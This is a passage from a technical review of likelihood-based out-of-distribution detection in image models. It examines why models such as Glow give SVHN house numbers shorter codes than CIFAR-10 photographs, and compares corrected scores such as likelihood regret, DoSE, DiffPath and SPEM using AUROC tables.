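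The proposition means that every test has a source that defeats it, though no single source need defeat every test. These sources can be ordinary. Bomatter and colleagues found that code length under a CIFAR-10 model can be no better than guessing at telling CelebA faces from CIFAR-10 images.

Choosing coordinates amounts to assuming how the unusual inputs are distributed. A threshold on density is the best test when they are evenly spread, and whether they are depends on the coordinates. For example, tiles with evenly spread side lengths do not have evenly spread areas. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* conjectures that one can always find a space in which the unusual inputs are evenly spread. The Knothe–Rosenblatt map provides such a space under mild conditions, but building it requires the density of the unusual inputs, which the operator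 does not have.

### A different question from the one asked

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) extends this criticism to most kinds of detector. An operator wants to know how likely it is that an input came from another source. If a fraction π of inputs come from a source r and the rest from the familiar source q, Bayes' rule gives

P(unusual | x) / P(familiar | x) = [π/(1 − π)] × r(x)/q(x)

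A density model estimates only q(x). The paper demonstrates the difference with familiar readings that follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unusual ones centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. The model is also a bell curve of that width, but its centre can move. The centre that best fits the familiar data is 0, while detection is best when the centre is far below 0, because the code length then rises steadily with the reading. A centre of −2 is already enough to show the effect:

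| Centre of model | Extra bits per familiar reading | AUROC, unusual readings around 2 | AUROC, unusual readings around −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −2 | 2.89 | 0.921 | 0.145 |

The worse model does better only because its error happens to help it detect unusual readings above 0. On unusual readings below 0, it does much worse than guessing.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with images. They treated a trained Glow as the true source, drew 40,000 images from it and trained a second Glow on these for only 50 epochs. The second model encoded new samples at 3.67 bits per dimension, compared with 3.45 for the true source. Yet it detected CelebA faces slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

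The Gaussian mixture experiment in the 2025 paper used the features of a ResNet-50 classifier, the internal values it uses to make its decision. Each ImageNet class had one Gaussian cluster centred on the class average, and all the clusters shared a covariance matrix estimated from the data. Moving that matrix towards the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, worsened the fit but steadily raised the AUROC for detecting images of objects outside the 1,000 familiar classes.

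A likely reason is that the fitted covariance magnifies deviations in directions where familiar features vary little, whether or not those directions help to identify new objects. In related tests, choosing the directions with the help of the unusual images themselves raised the AUROC of a distance-based detector by more than 0.10 on average. But the directions that suited one set of unusual images worsened detection of other sets. The identity matrix's success may be just as specific to the images tested.

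The paper also tested a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet, using its average denoising error to approximate code length. The score worked reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, but failed badly on close-ups of textures. The model had never trained on the texture images, but it often restored noisy versions of them accurately, which gave them a low denoising error and hence a short code. The failure occurred even though the model works on a compressed version of each image, which leaves out some pixel detail.

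Typicality still requires a choice of what to measure. For 3,072 independent standard Gaussian values, the origin is extremely unusual in its distance from the centre, the measure used in the typicality argument, but the average of its values is ordinary. A point with every value equal to 1 is at a typical distance from the centre, but its average is 55 standard deviations from the expected value of 0.

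For a more practical example, suppose cats and dogs are equally common in the familiar data, but the dogs belong to 1,000 breeds and the cats to ten. If the breeds within each species are equally common, a model of breeds gives each dog a code 6.6 bits longer than a cat's. The difference correctly reflects how rare each breed is, but it doesn't help an operator who wants to detect other animals. The operator needs a model that merges the breeds and records only whether the animal is a cat or a dog, just as merging the dark shades made the white pixels stand out.

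### Choosing the representation on purpose

A natural response is to keep code length as the score but choose what to encode. Ding and colleagues pass each image through a fixed, pretrained encoder, a network that turns the image into several hundred or a few thousand features. They then train a small diffusion model on the features of familiar images, convert it into a continuous flow to obtain a density, and flag images whose features have low density. Training the diffusion model takes about 12 minutes on one graphics card and requires no class labels or examples of unusual images.

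The main test uses ImageNet as the familiar set and four other image collections as the unusual sets. The table gives the average AUROC for code length and for a simpler score, the distance to a nearby familiar image in feature space.

| Encoder | Images used to train the encoder | Code length | Distance to neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Labelled | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled | 0.932 | 0.931 |
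| DINO | Unlabelled | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| ResNet-50d | Labelled | 0.832 | 0.897 |
| BiT | Labelled | 0.817 | 0.852 |
| MAE | Unlabelled | 0.638 | 0.666 |

With the best encoder, code length works well, and supplying class labels to the diffusion model raises its AUROC to 0.964. But the encoder matters far more than the choice between the two scores. The inversion returns with features from MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. With these features, code length has an AUROC of 0.414 on iNaturalist, so photographs of plants and animals usually get shorter codes than familiar images.

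Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, found a similar pattern across 59 combinations of encoder and task. The difference between two detectors, a single Gaussian fitted to the features and a typicality score from a diffusion model, almost disappeared as the encoders grew larger. With a large DINOv3 encoder, the diffusion score reached an AUROC of 0.943 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, a pair on which pixel models do little better than guessing.

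Good features do not guarantee a good density model. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports an average AUROC of 0.873 for code length on features of CIFAR-10 when the unusual images were similar photographs. On a set of 200 ImageNet classes, the figure was only 0.522. A single Gaussian reached 0.709 on the same features and a nearest-neighbour score 0.816, so the features contained useful information that the diffusion model did not capture. The paper suggests that the model may have needed more capacity.

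Ding and colleagues found that diffusion models with shorter codes for familiar DINOv2 features were also better at detecting unusual images. This is the opposite of the result with the Gaussian mixture. The two experiments used different features and different ways of making the fit worse, so neither establishes a general rule.

Choosing features also means judging which differences matter. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) shows this by applying the same density method to features from three encoders. CIFAR-10 is the familiar set, and the last column uses CIFAR-10 images damaged by, for example, blur or noise.

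| Encoder | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Damaged CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |

DINOv2 is best at detecting new kinds of object but barely detects damage, because it was trained to ignore it. ResNet-50 has the opposite strengths. An operator should therefore choose a different encoder for detecting faulty cameras than for detecting unknown animals.

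For the figures in the table, Bhuyan standardises the features, shifting and rescaling them to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This multiplies every density by the same constant, so it could not change the ranking if the model were perfect. Yet for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.770 with standardised features and 0.697 without. The difference must come from how well the diffusion models learned the densities, so estimation error remains a problem in feature space.

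To avoid relying on one encoder, Bhuyan converts each code length into a tail probability and uses the smallest as the score. This gives an AUROC of at least 0.94 on all three sets in the table and on a set of textures. Combining three detectors also produces more false alarms, because any one of them can raise an alarm. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, three independent detectors would each have to flag only about 1.7 per cent of familiar images.

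Combining encoders cannot recover a distinction that all of them have discarded. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports a classifier trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a task that did not require it to distinguish dogs from cats. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and a distance-based detector scored 0.537 on dogs. Encoders trained on broader collections do better, partly because fewer inputs fall outside their training data. In the same paper, detection of objects outside the 1,000 familiar ImageNet classes improved sharply for models pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet that contained those objects. The labelled encoders in Ding and colleagues' tests had also been trained on that larger collection, so some of the supposedly unfamiliar images may have shown objects the encoders had already learned to recognise.

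## Would a perfect model still give simple images short codes?

Better features improve detection, but they don't settle whether the pixel models were wrong. The 2018 Glow model gives house numbers shorter codes than CIFAR-10 photographs. These short codes are errors unless a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would also produce them, which depends on whether the process behind CIFAR-10 could occasionally produce a house number.

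If the source of the training images could never produce a house number, as Zhang and colleagues assume, a perfect model gives every house number an infinitely long code. Any model that gives house numbers shorter codes than training images is then in error. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain the shorter codes by the lower entropy of house numbers. This explanation can hold for a perfect model only if the two sources overlap, because otherwise the mismatch between the house numbers and the model is infinite and outweighs any difference in entropy. The explanation does not require overlap for a trained model that gives every image some probability.

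Zhang and colleagues note that Nalisnick and colleagues made the typicality argument about the model's typical set, while later papers applied it to the data distribution. Only the later version requires the distributions of real photographs and house-number images to overlap.

Kamkari and colleagues make two claims that are hard to reconcile. They find it "extremely plausible" that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have no images in common, yet they reject poor model fit as the cause of the inversions because likelihood also fails to separate unfamiliar images from images that the model generated. A model's density is exact for its own samples, so this failure shows that an inversion can occur under a perfect density for some source. But the source here is the model, so the result doesn't show that an inversion can occur under a perfect density for real photographs. If CIFAR-10 and SVHN really don't overlap,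 a model of CIFAR-10 that gives SVHN images short codes still assigns them too much density.

### How small an overlap is enough

Suppose the CIFAR-10 source produces house numbers like those in SVHN with probability ε. A code could then use −log₂ ε bits to indicate that an image is a house number, followed by the best code for house numbers. A perfect model's code for that image is at least as short.

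The Glow trained on SVHN uses about 6,320 bits to encode a house number, and the one trained on CIFAR-10 uses about 10,640 to encode a photograph. On these figures, house numbers get shorter codes than photographs unless announcing that an image is a house number takes more than about 4,320 bits. Better models would shorten both codes, and nobody knows the true entropies. But even if photographs take 7,680 bits each, as in the best 2025 model, and the code for house numbers doesn't improve, the margin is about 1,360 bits. A perfect model would then still give house numbers shorter codes even if they made up only one in 2^1,360 of the images in its distribution.

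No dataset is large enough to reveal an overlap that small. If N photographs include no house number, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on ε is about 3/N. For the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, that limit is one in 20,000, or about 14 bits. For 80 million photographs, it would be about 25 bits. A source with ε = 0 and one with ε = 2^(−1,360) would in practice produce the same training images, so a learning algorithm would return the same model for both. That model must be wrong about at least one of them.

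The description of the source matters too. CIFAR-10 contains trucks and ships, which often have numbers painted on them, and a tight crop of such a number could look much like a house number. Whether that crop counts as a possible CIFAR-10 image depends on how people collected and labelled the images, and that information isn't in the pixels.

### Does overlap have absurd consequences?

Zhang and colleagues can't test for overlap directly, so they argue that it would have implausible consequences. One is that no detector could separate the two sources perfectly. This is true, but the errors would be negligible. If house numbers make up 2^(−1,360) of the familiar source, a detector that flags every house number raises a false alarm on only that fraction of familiar inputs.

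The other consequence is that a wrong model could detect unfamiliar inputs better than a perfect one. Let p be the familiar source and r the unfamiliar one. A model with probabilities proportional to p(x)/r(x) ranks inputs by their likelihood ratio, and no other ranking does better. Shannon's four-letter source shows the effect:

| Letter | Familiar source | Unfamiliar source | Model proportional to the ratio |
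|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4375 |
| C | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.21875 |
| D | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.21875 |

Code length has an AUROC of 0.41 under a perfect model of the familiar source, slightly worse than chance, and 0.61 under the wrong model. The wrong model detects unfamiliar inputs better even though it uses an average of 2.35 bits per familiar letter instead of 1.75.

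Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a Glow model as the true source shows the same effect with images. The exact density detected CelebA faces with an AUROC of 0.96, and a smaller, partly trained copy reached 0.98. The copy gave longer codes to both the Glow's own samples and the faces, but the increase was larger for the faces.

The difference is small and was measured on one pair of image sets. The faces already had longer codes under the exact density, so there was no inversion to explain. The result gives no reason to think that photographs and house numbers don't overlap, because a wrong model's advantage follows from the likelihood ratio.

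### Sources with a known answer

Lu and colleagues had a different aim, but they came close to a direct test when they retrained models on only the lowest-density tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images. If we treat that selection as the source, it contains only images whose density under the original model is below a cut-off. Plain images have densities above the cut-off, so a perfect model of this source would give them infinitely long codes.

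The retrained models did not do this. Glow kept its original ranking of the test images, and the other two models nearly did. The correlations were 0.91 and 0.98 for PixelCNN++ at two points in training, and 0.80 and 0.94 for iGPT. Plain images still tended to get the shortest codes. This is the clearest evidence that trained models make the kind of error Zhang and colleagues describe. It doesn't show that the short codes for house numbers under an ordinary CIFAR-10 model are also errors, because the full dataset does contain plain images.

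The bias towards plain images also depends on the architecture. After training on a single busy image, PixelCNN++ no longer ranked images in its usual order (correlation 0.13), unlike Glow and iGPT. It seemed instead to rank them by their resemblance to the training image in colour and texture. Part of Glow's ranking was present before any training, when its correlation was 0.48, compared with close to zero for iGPT and PixelCNN++.

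Guth and colleagues tested whether a network can learn a known density where there are no samples. They used their mixture of two Gaussians, whose samples lie on two shells with a wide gap between them. Ordinary score matching trains a network to predict the gradient of the log density, which is its slope in every direction. The network learned the gradient accurately on the shells but not in the gap. The difference in log density between the shells is the sum of the slopes along a path across the gap, so the network got this difference wrong too. Correcting the overall normalisation didn't fix the error.

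Their own method also trains on samples with added noise, and on how the density changes as the noise increases. Heavy noise merges the two shells, which gives the network examples that link them. The method recovered the true density, so errors away from the data depend partly on the training method, and a better method can remove them in at least a simple case. But with Laine and Tomlin's 20 Gaussian clusters, even models of exactly the right form put much of their probability in the wrong places.

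For photographs there is no true density to compare with, so the agreement between Guth and colleagues' two ImageNet networks could reflect a shared bias. The networks also needed the most training data to agree on high-density images. Guth and colleagues take good compression of test images as a sign that the bias is small, but a model could misplace a small amount of probability and still compress those images almost as well.

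### Training a model to reject chosen images

If short codes for unfamiliar images are errors, another question is whether the networks could avoid them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it for two more epochs with 80 Million Tiny Images as examples of outliers, after removing the CIFAR images from that collection. For a familiar image x and an outlier y, the loss was

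max(0, number of pixels + code length of x − code length of y)

with code lengths in natural units. The loss reaches zero once the outlier's code is longer by at least one unit per pixel. The test sets were separate from the outliers used in training.

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.158 | 0.758 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.524 | 0.685 |
| Textures | 0.694 | 0.888 |
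| Places365, photographs of scenes | 0.748 | 0.893 |
| Noise with only the two extreme values | 0.442 | 0.565 |
| Mean of all eight sets | 0.658 | 0.837 |

Two epochs of extra training reversed the SVHN inversion, but the detector was still poor at strict settings. To catch 95 per cent of SVHN images, it would have to flag 87 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how the training changed the code lengths of CIFAR-10 images in this test. The loss depends only on a difference in code length, so by itself it doesn't keep those codes short.

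Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP from the start to raise the likelihood of one image set and lower that of another. The model separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 from CelebA (faces), and FashionMNIST from MNIST. But a flow trained to reject faces still gave house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 images, and one trained to reject house numbers still gave faces about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 images. The effect was specific to the chosen outliers, whereas the more varied outliers used by Hendrycks and colleagues helped with several new sets. Kirichenko and colleagues show their results as histograms and don't give a figure for any loss of likelihood on familiar images.

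Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST five times in the ordinary way and five times with an added penalty on the likelihood of MNIST digits. The penalty raised the AUROC from 0.097 to 1.000. The mean log-likelihood of new clothing images fell from −1,550 to −1,562 nats, so their codes grew by about 17 bits per image, or 0.02 bits per dimension. The standard deviation across runs of the same method was 6 or 7 nats, so the increase is probably real but very small. If clothing and digits don't overlap, the penalty wouldn't lengthen an ideal model's codes for clothing, because moving probability away from digits could only shorten them. The extra 17 bits presumably come from the harder training task.

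Two networks with the same architecture can thus compress clothing almost equally well even though only one of them gives digits shorter codes than clothing. That network compresses clothing slightly better. This agrees with the proof by Kirichenko and colleagues that maximum likelihood doesn't determine the code lengths of unfamiliar images. They also point out that the exact optimum for a finite training set puts all the probability on the training images, so any new photograph would have an infinitely long code. Only the model's inductive biases prevent this.

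None of these experiments shows that the low density is correct. The networks gave digits or house numbers long codes because the researchers supplied those images and penalised short codes for them. If the clothing source had a 2^(−1,360) chance of producing a digit, the penalised model could be the one that's wrong, and the error would not make it compress clothing any worse.

### Photographs that are nearly blank

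Overlap is easier to establish for the plainest images, because real collections contain some of them. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) compared CIFAR-10 photographs with images generated by a residual flow. It drew a ball around each photograph, just large enough to reach the fifth-nearest other photograph, and counted the generated images inside. The balls around 48,373 photographs contained no generated images, but four contained more than 10,000 each. One of those four surrounds a "very gray ship image", perhaps taken from above at night. The counts partly reflect the size of the balls, since an unusual photograph has distant neighbours and therefore a larger ball. Still, the ship image is in CIFAR-10, although the paper describes it as apparently out-of-distribution.

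Suppose one photograph in 50,000 is nearly blank. Signaling that an image is of this kind takes about 16 bits. If describing its faint detail takes another 2,000, a perfect code for the whole source needs at most about 2,016 bits for the image, compared with 7,680 for an average photograph under the best 2025 model. So a perfect model can give a rare and odd-looking image one of the shortest codes. The ImageNet photographs with the highest density in Guth and colleagues' model are images like this, with small objects on blank and often white backgrounds.

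We should therefore expect a perfect model to give nearly blank photographs short codes. The argument doesn't extend to every simple image. Karczewski and colleagues found that models trained on data without cartoons gave very high density to some cartoon-like drawings, and we can't tell from that data whether the true probability of such drawings is tiny or zero.

### An experiment with a controlled overlap

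No set of photographs can show whether CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlap, but an experiment could measure how strongly trained models respond to overlap. Researchers could draw images from a Glow with a known density, as Zhang and colleagues did, and discard every image whose compressed file is smaller than some cut-off. The density of the remaining source is the Glow's density divided by the share of images kept, and zero for images below the cut-off. A new model trained on this source would therefore be wrong to give simple images below the cut-off shorter codes than its training images.

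A second version would let simple images through at a known rate, such as one in 10,000, and compare the learned codes with the exact ones. The cut-off would have to remove a noticeable share of the Glow's samples, or the two training sets would hardly differ. If simple images got equally short codes in both versions, a short code from a trained model would be no evidence that the sources overlap. If their codes became much longer when the training source excluded them, the short codes of house numbers under CIFAR-10 models would be some evidence for overlap. The experiment would need several architectures, because PixelCNN++ and Glow behave differently after training on a single image.

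## Which corrected scores work, and what does the work in them?

An operator does not need to know whether an input's short code is an error if another score detects that the input is out-of-distribution. Researchers have proposed many such scores since 2018, most of them still based on a density model. A score that succeeds by recovering information already in the code length supports the original proposal, while one that succeeds for another reason replaces it. Which scores work, and why, may also depend on whether the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images, more complex, or close to them in content.

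### Measuring the encoder's mistakes

In a VAE, the encoder proposes hidden values for any image in a single pass, using weights fitted to the whole training set. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, keep the decoder fixed and tune the encoder to one test image for 100 steps. The score is the number of bits this saves:

regret(x) = bound on code length before tuning − bound after tuning

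Refitting the encoder to a familiar image should shorten its code only a little, because training has already fitted the encoder to similar images. Regret measures this reduction. With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on SVHN rises from 0.193 for plain code length to 0.875 for regret.

The name suggests a comparison of two likelihoods, but the model's own likelihood cancels. Tuning the encoder changes only the bound's excess over the true code length, which is the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the true posterior, so

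regret(x) = KL before tuning − KL after tuning

Suppose the true code lengths are 8,000 bits for a house number and 11,000 for a photograph. The encoder adds 300 bits to the first and 100 to the second, and tuning cuts both excesses to 50. The regret is the number of bits saved by tuning, which is 250 for the house number and 50 for the photograph, so the house number looks more unusual despite its shorter code. An encoder that found the best hidden values for every image would make every regret zero, however good the density was. Regret therefore detects unfamiliar images because encoders generalise poorly to them, and it replaces code length rather than correcting it.

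It also works only while the decoder stays fixed. When Xiao and colleagues tuned the decoder as well, the AUROC on SVHN fell to 0.195, probably because the whole network can quickly fit any single image.

### Several measurements instead of one

*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) extends the typicality test from one measurement to several. For Glow, the measurements are the log-likelihood and its two parts, the latent density and the volume term. One version of the method fits a smooth curve to the distribution of each measurement over the training images, and flags a new image if its values are rare. A second version uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training values of all three measurements together.

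This helps when two sources have similar totals made up of different parts. Suppose the latent density adds 9 bits per dimension to a familiar image's code and the volume term removes 6, while for an unfamiliar image the latent density adds 8 and the volume term removes 5. Both codes take 3 bits per dimension, so neither code length nor typicality can distinguish the images, but comparing the two terms separately can. With a Glow trained on CelebA, the typicality test had an AUROC of 0.634 on CIFAR-10, while density-of-states estimation (DoSE) reached 0.861 with the curves and 0.949 with the boundary.

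DoSE keeps the code length as one of its measurements but doesn't assume that a longer code means a more unusual input. The method depends on how a particular network divides the density between its two parts, and a constant-volume flow would divide it differently. Morningstar and colleagues derived a bound to identify the most informative measurement, but several measurements scored about equally well on it, so they use them all. *Inference, Fast and Slow* applies a similar approach to VAEs. When the likelihood is unreliable, the paper estimates the density of the statistics used to compute it.

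A probabilistic circuit offers many more measurements. It starts with simple distributions for single variables, multiplies distributions over separate groups of variables, and mixes distributions over the same group. Every node is therefore a distribution over some group of variables, and the top node covers the whole input. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compute an input's probability at many nodes, average these over a batch, and measure how far the averages are from the values the circuit predicts.

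The circuit's structure lets them calculate the predicted averages and their covariance matrix Σ exactly, so they can set a threshold without held-out data. For a batch of T inputs, they flag the batch when the squared distance exceeds

tr(Σ)/T + z √(2 tr(Σ²))/T

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first term is the squared distance that sampling alone produces on average, and the second allows for its spread, with z = 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent.

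On five tabular datasets, with one class as the familiar source and the others as unfamiliar, the test detected 72 per cent of unfamiliar batches of ten, while a test on the top node's likelihood detected 28 per cent. For batches of 100, the figures were 99 and 54 per cent. On single inputs the new test was useless, because it detected only 4 per cent of unfamiliar inputs, about the same as its false-alarm rate. Bhumika K and colleagues chose which types of node to include by comparing detection rates on these same datasets, so the headline results include some tuning. In that comparison, their choice detected 92 per cent of unfamiliar batches of 100, and the full set of nodes detected 81 per cent.

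This score is the closest in this section to the original proposal. It uses no outside knowledge, and every measurement is the likelihood of some part of the input. But it also flags unexpectedly high likelihoods, and its threshold is set using samples from the circuit rather than real data. With batches of 1,000, it flagged 18 per cent of familiar tabular batches instead of the intended 5. On full-size MNIST digits, reduced to black and white, it flagged 82 per cent. With a large enough batch, the test detects the circuit's own errors and can't distinguish them from a change of source. The method currently works only with discrete variables.

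### Following an image into noise

Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, compute a different kind of score from a diffusion model. They add noise to an image at 100 different strengths and have the model restore it each time. The model can restore almost any image when there is little noise, but when there is a lot it tends to produce a new image of the familiar kind. They measure the error of each restoration, standardise it against the errors for held-out familiar images, and average the results. A model trained on CIFAR-10 detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.979.

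Restoration error alone doesn't explain this. An ordinary autoencoder's pixel error scored 0.032 on the same pair, a worse inversion than code length's. A diffusion model's pixel error from a single noise strength scored 0.378. The full method uses many noise strengths and also adds a second error measure, LPIPS, which compares the two images by their features in AlexNet, an image classifier. Those features are outside knowledge, and the published comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from them.

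Squared denoising errors, suitably weighted and added up over the noise strengths, form the variational bound on a diffusion model's code length. Standardising the errors gives every noise strength the same influence on the score, unlike the bound. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reweights the bound more explicitly, by dividing the part from low noise strengths by the total. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses a denoising error to screen actions in reinforcement learning from recorded data. This error is close to a single term of the bound, although the paper calls it a "likelihood-free surrogate" and its calculation doesn't involve a likelihood.

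In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) use one diffusion model trained on ImageNet instead of training a density model on the familiar images. Their method, DiffPath, uses the diffusion model to carry each image along a smooth path to noise. It records how fast the image changes along the path and how sharply the path bends, and fits a simple density to those numbers for the familiar images. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the bending measure had an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.091 for the code length from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

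So a model that never trained on CIFAR-10 can separate it from SVHN using one number per image. This suggests that the two sets differ in some general property of images, which a detector can find without knowing much about CIFAR-10. But one number can also miss large differences. In the example that Heng and colleagues use to justify the method, each source is a Gaussian, and the measure is proportional to the distance of its centre from the origin. Two sources centred at equal distances on opposite sides of the origin would give the same value, however far apart they were.

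DiffPath's result for CIFAR-10 against CelebA depended heavily on how the images were resized. DiffPath may do better with a diffusion model trained on the familiar data. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) trained diffusion models on its own scientific datasets, and a version of DiffPath with more measurements slightly outperformed the paper's proposed flow.

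Bomatter and colleagues look only at the end of the path. If their flow has learned CIFAR-10 well, it should turn a familiar photograph into 3,072 independent values from a standard Gaussian. Their detector, Signal in the Noise, tests a single image for this in two ways:

- The Anderson–Darling statistic sorts the values and measures how far they depart from a bell curve.
- The power spectrum describes the values as a sum of waves. For pure noise, the standard deviation of the waves' power equals its mean, so the ratio of the two is 1. Leftover patterns concentrate the power in a few waves and raise the ratio.

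The detector ranks each statistic against held-out familiar images and uses the higher rank as the score. It uses the flow's map from images to noise but never calculates a density. The second test resembles the white-noise test on an autoregressive model's residuals. Both tests work when the model fails to remove structure it hasn't learned.

The house numbers in SVHN often left checkerboard patterns in the noise, and the detector's AUROC on that dataset was 0.946. Over 19 kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 images, its average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.59 for code length and 0.78 for DoSE. The detector handles flat backgrounds poorly. The flow leaves them as visible patches in the noise, so even some plain CIFAR-10 photographs get very high scores.

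### When the flow receives only noise

Kim and Yoon try to correct the code-length score by making unfamiliar images more complex. A source's average code length cannot be less than its entropy, and adding noise raises this minimum.

They first tested this by adding noise only to the house numbers. With Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the AUROC approached 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of more than about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or some 2.6 brightness levels. A short calculation shows why so little is enough. Gaussian noise of that strength has an entropy of

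½ log₂(2πe × 2.56²) ≈ 3.40 bits per value

and adding it to an independent image can't produce a lower entropy than this. Under the 2018 Glow, clean house numbers took 2.39 bits per dimension and photographs 3.46. The noise alone almost closes the gap, and whatever variation remains in the house numbers adds to it.

An operator can't add noise only to the unfamiliar images without knowing which they are. The full method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), therefore uses a second network to decide how much noise each image receives:

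1. Pass every familiar training image through ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet, clip unusually large feature values, and store the features.
2. Compute the features of the new image and find its highest cosine similarity, λ, to any stored image. A λ of 1 means that the features point in the same direction.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ) to the new image.
4. Use the code length of the noisy image under the flow as the score.

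For example, a photograph with λ = 0.95 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a house number with λ = 0.85 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.06. Tripling the standard deviation raises the noise's entropy by log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits per value, which is about 4,870 bits for a whole image. In 2018, the codes for house numbers were shorter than those for photographs by less than this, 3,300 bits.

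With a residual flow trained on CIFAR-10, SPEM raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.026 to 0.992. But Kim and Yoon got 0.994 with a version that discards the image and gives the flow only noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 × (1 − λ).

They conclude that the order of a flow's code lengths depends on entropy rather than on what an image shows. The experiment supports that, but it also shows that the flow isn't detecting anything. In the noise-only version, the image affects the flow's input only through λ, so no score computed from that input can separate the sources better than the best test on λ itself. The flow uses a lot of computation to measure the strength of noise that the method has just added.

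The detection comes from the pretrained features. Used alone as the score, λ had an AUROC of 0.995 on this pair and matched or beat SPEM on nine of the ten pairs tested. Kim and Yoon say they don't claim that SPEM surpasses it. With Glow as the flow and CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, AUROC rose from 0.866 to 0.934 when the house number was discarded from the input, so the image content made detection worse.

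Two further tests were meant to show that the flow can improve detection. In the first, Kim and Yoon replaced the real similarities with random ones that separate the sources only moderately (AUROC about 0.76). SPEM then scored between 0.785 and 0.819, so the flow did help. However, SVHN was the familiar set in this test, and plain code length under a residual flow had already scored at least 0.995 on all three pairs, so adding the random similarities destroyed most of that signal.

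The second test used MNIST digits with 15 kinds of damage. SPEM was slightly better than λ for changes such as brightness and slightly worse for changes such as rotation and scale. The largest difference was 0.02.

Kim and Yoon set the noise multiplier after checking its effect on the evaluation pairs. This probably matters little, since they used one value for all ten pairs and results hardly changed for values between 0.3 and 0.5. The features matter much more. The AUROC for CIFAR-100 against SVHN fell from 0.936 to 0.847 without the clipping step. The AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST was 0.964 with ResNet-50 and 0.862 with the larger ResNet-101.

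### Simpler, more complex and similar images

The next table lists AUROCs from five set-ups, and only figures from the same set-up are comparable. Arrows point from the familiar dataset to the unfamiliar one. Morningstar et al. trained five models for each familiar dataset. Xiao et al. compared 5,000 random images from each dataset. Graham et al. and Bomatter et al. reduced CelebA images to 32 by 32 pixels, and Kim and Yoon resized the images in every dataset to that size. CelebA is about as complex as CIFAR-10, and SVHN is simpler.

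| Set-up and model | Score | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | SVHN → CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 → CelebA | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 upside down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morningstar and colleagues, Glow | Code length | 0.064 | 0.990 | 0.914 | 0.505 |
| Same | Typicality | 0.870 | 0.970 | 0.848 | 0.501 |
| Same | DoSE, curves | 0.973 | 0.988 | 0.976 | 0.533 |
| Xiao and colleagues, VAE | Code length | 0.193 | 0.982 | 0.465 | – |
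| Same | Complexity score, PNG | 0.912 | 0.524 | 0.641 | – |
| Same | Likelihood regret | 0.875 | 0.924 | 0.714 | – |
| Graham and colleagues, Glow | Code length | 0.061 | 0.990 | 0.523 | 0.505 |
| Same | DoSE, boundary | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.546 | 0.510 |
| Graham and colleagues, diffusion | Restoration error | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.685 | 0.632 |
| Bomatter and colleagues, flow matching | Code length | 0.105 | 0.980 | 0.496 | – |
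| Same | DoSE, curves | 0.802 | 0.984 | 0.432 | – |
| Same | Complexity score, PNG | 0.782 | 0.729 | 0.615 | – |
| Same | Signal in the Noise | 0.946 | 0.986 | 0.671 | – |
| Kim and Yoon, residual flow | Code length | 0.026 | 0.997 | 0.635 | – |
| Same | SPEM | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.983 | – |
| Same | SPEM, noise only | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.988 | – |
| ResNet-152, no flow | Feature similarity λ | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.989 | – |

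Every correction in the table works reasonably well when the unfamiliar images are simpler. The corrections have very little in common, so success on this pair is poor evidence for any one explanation of the inversion.

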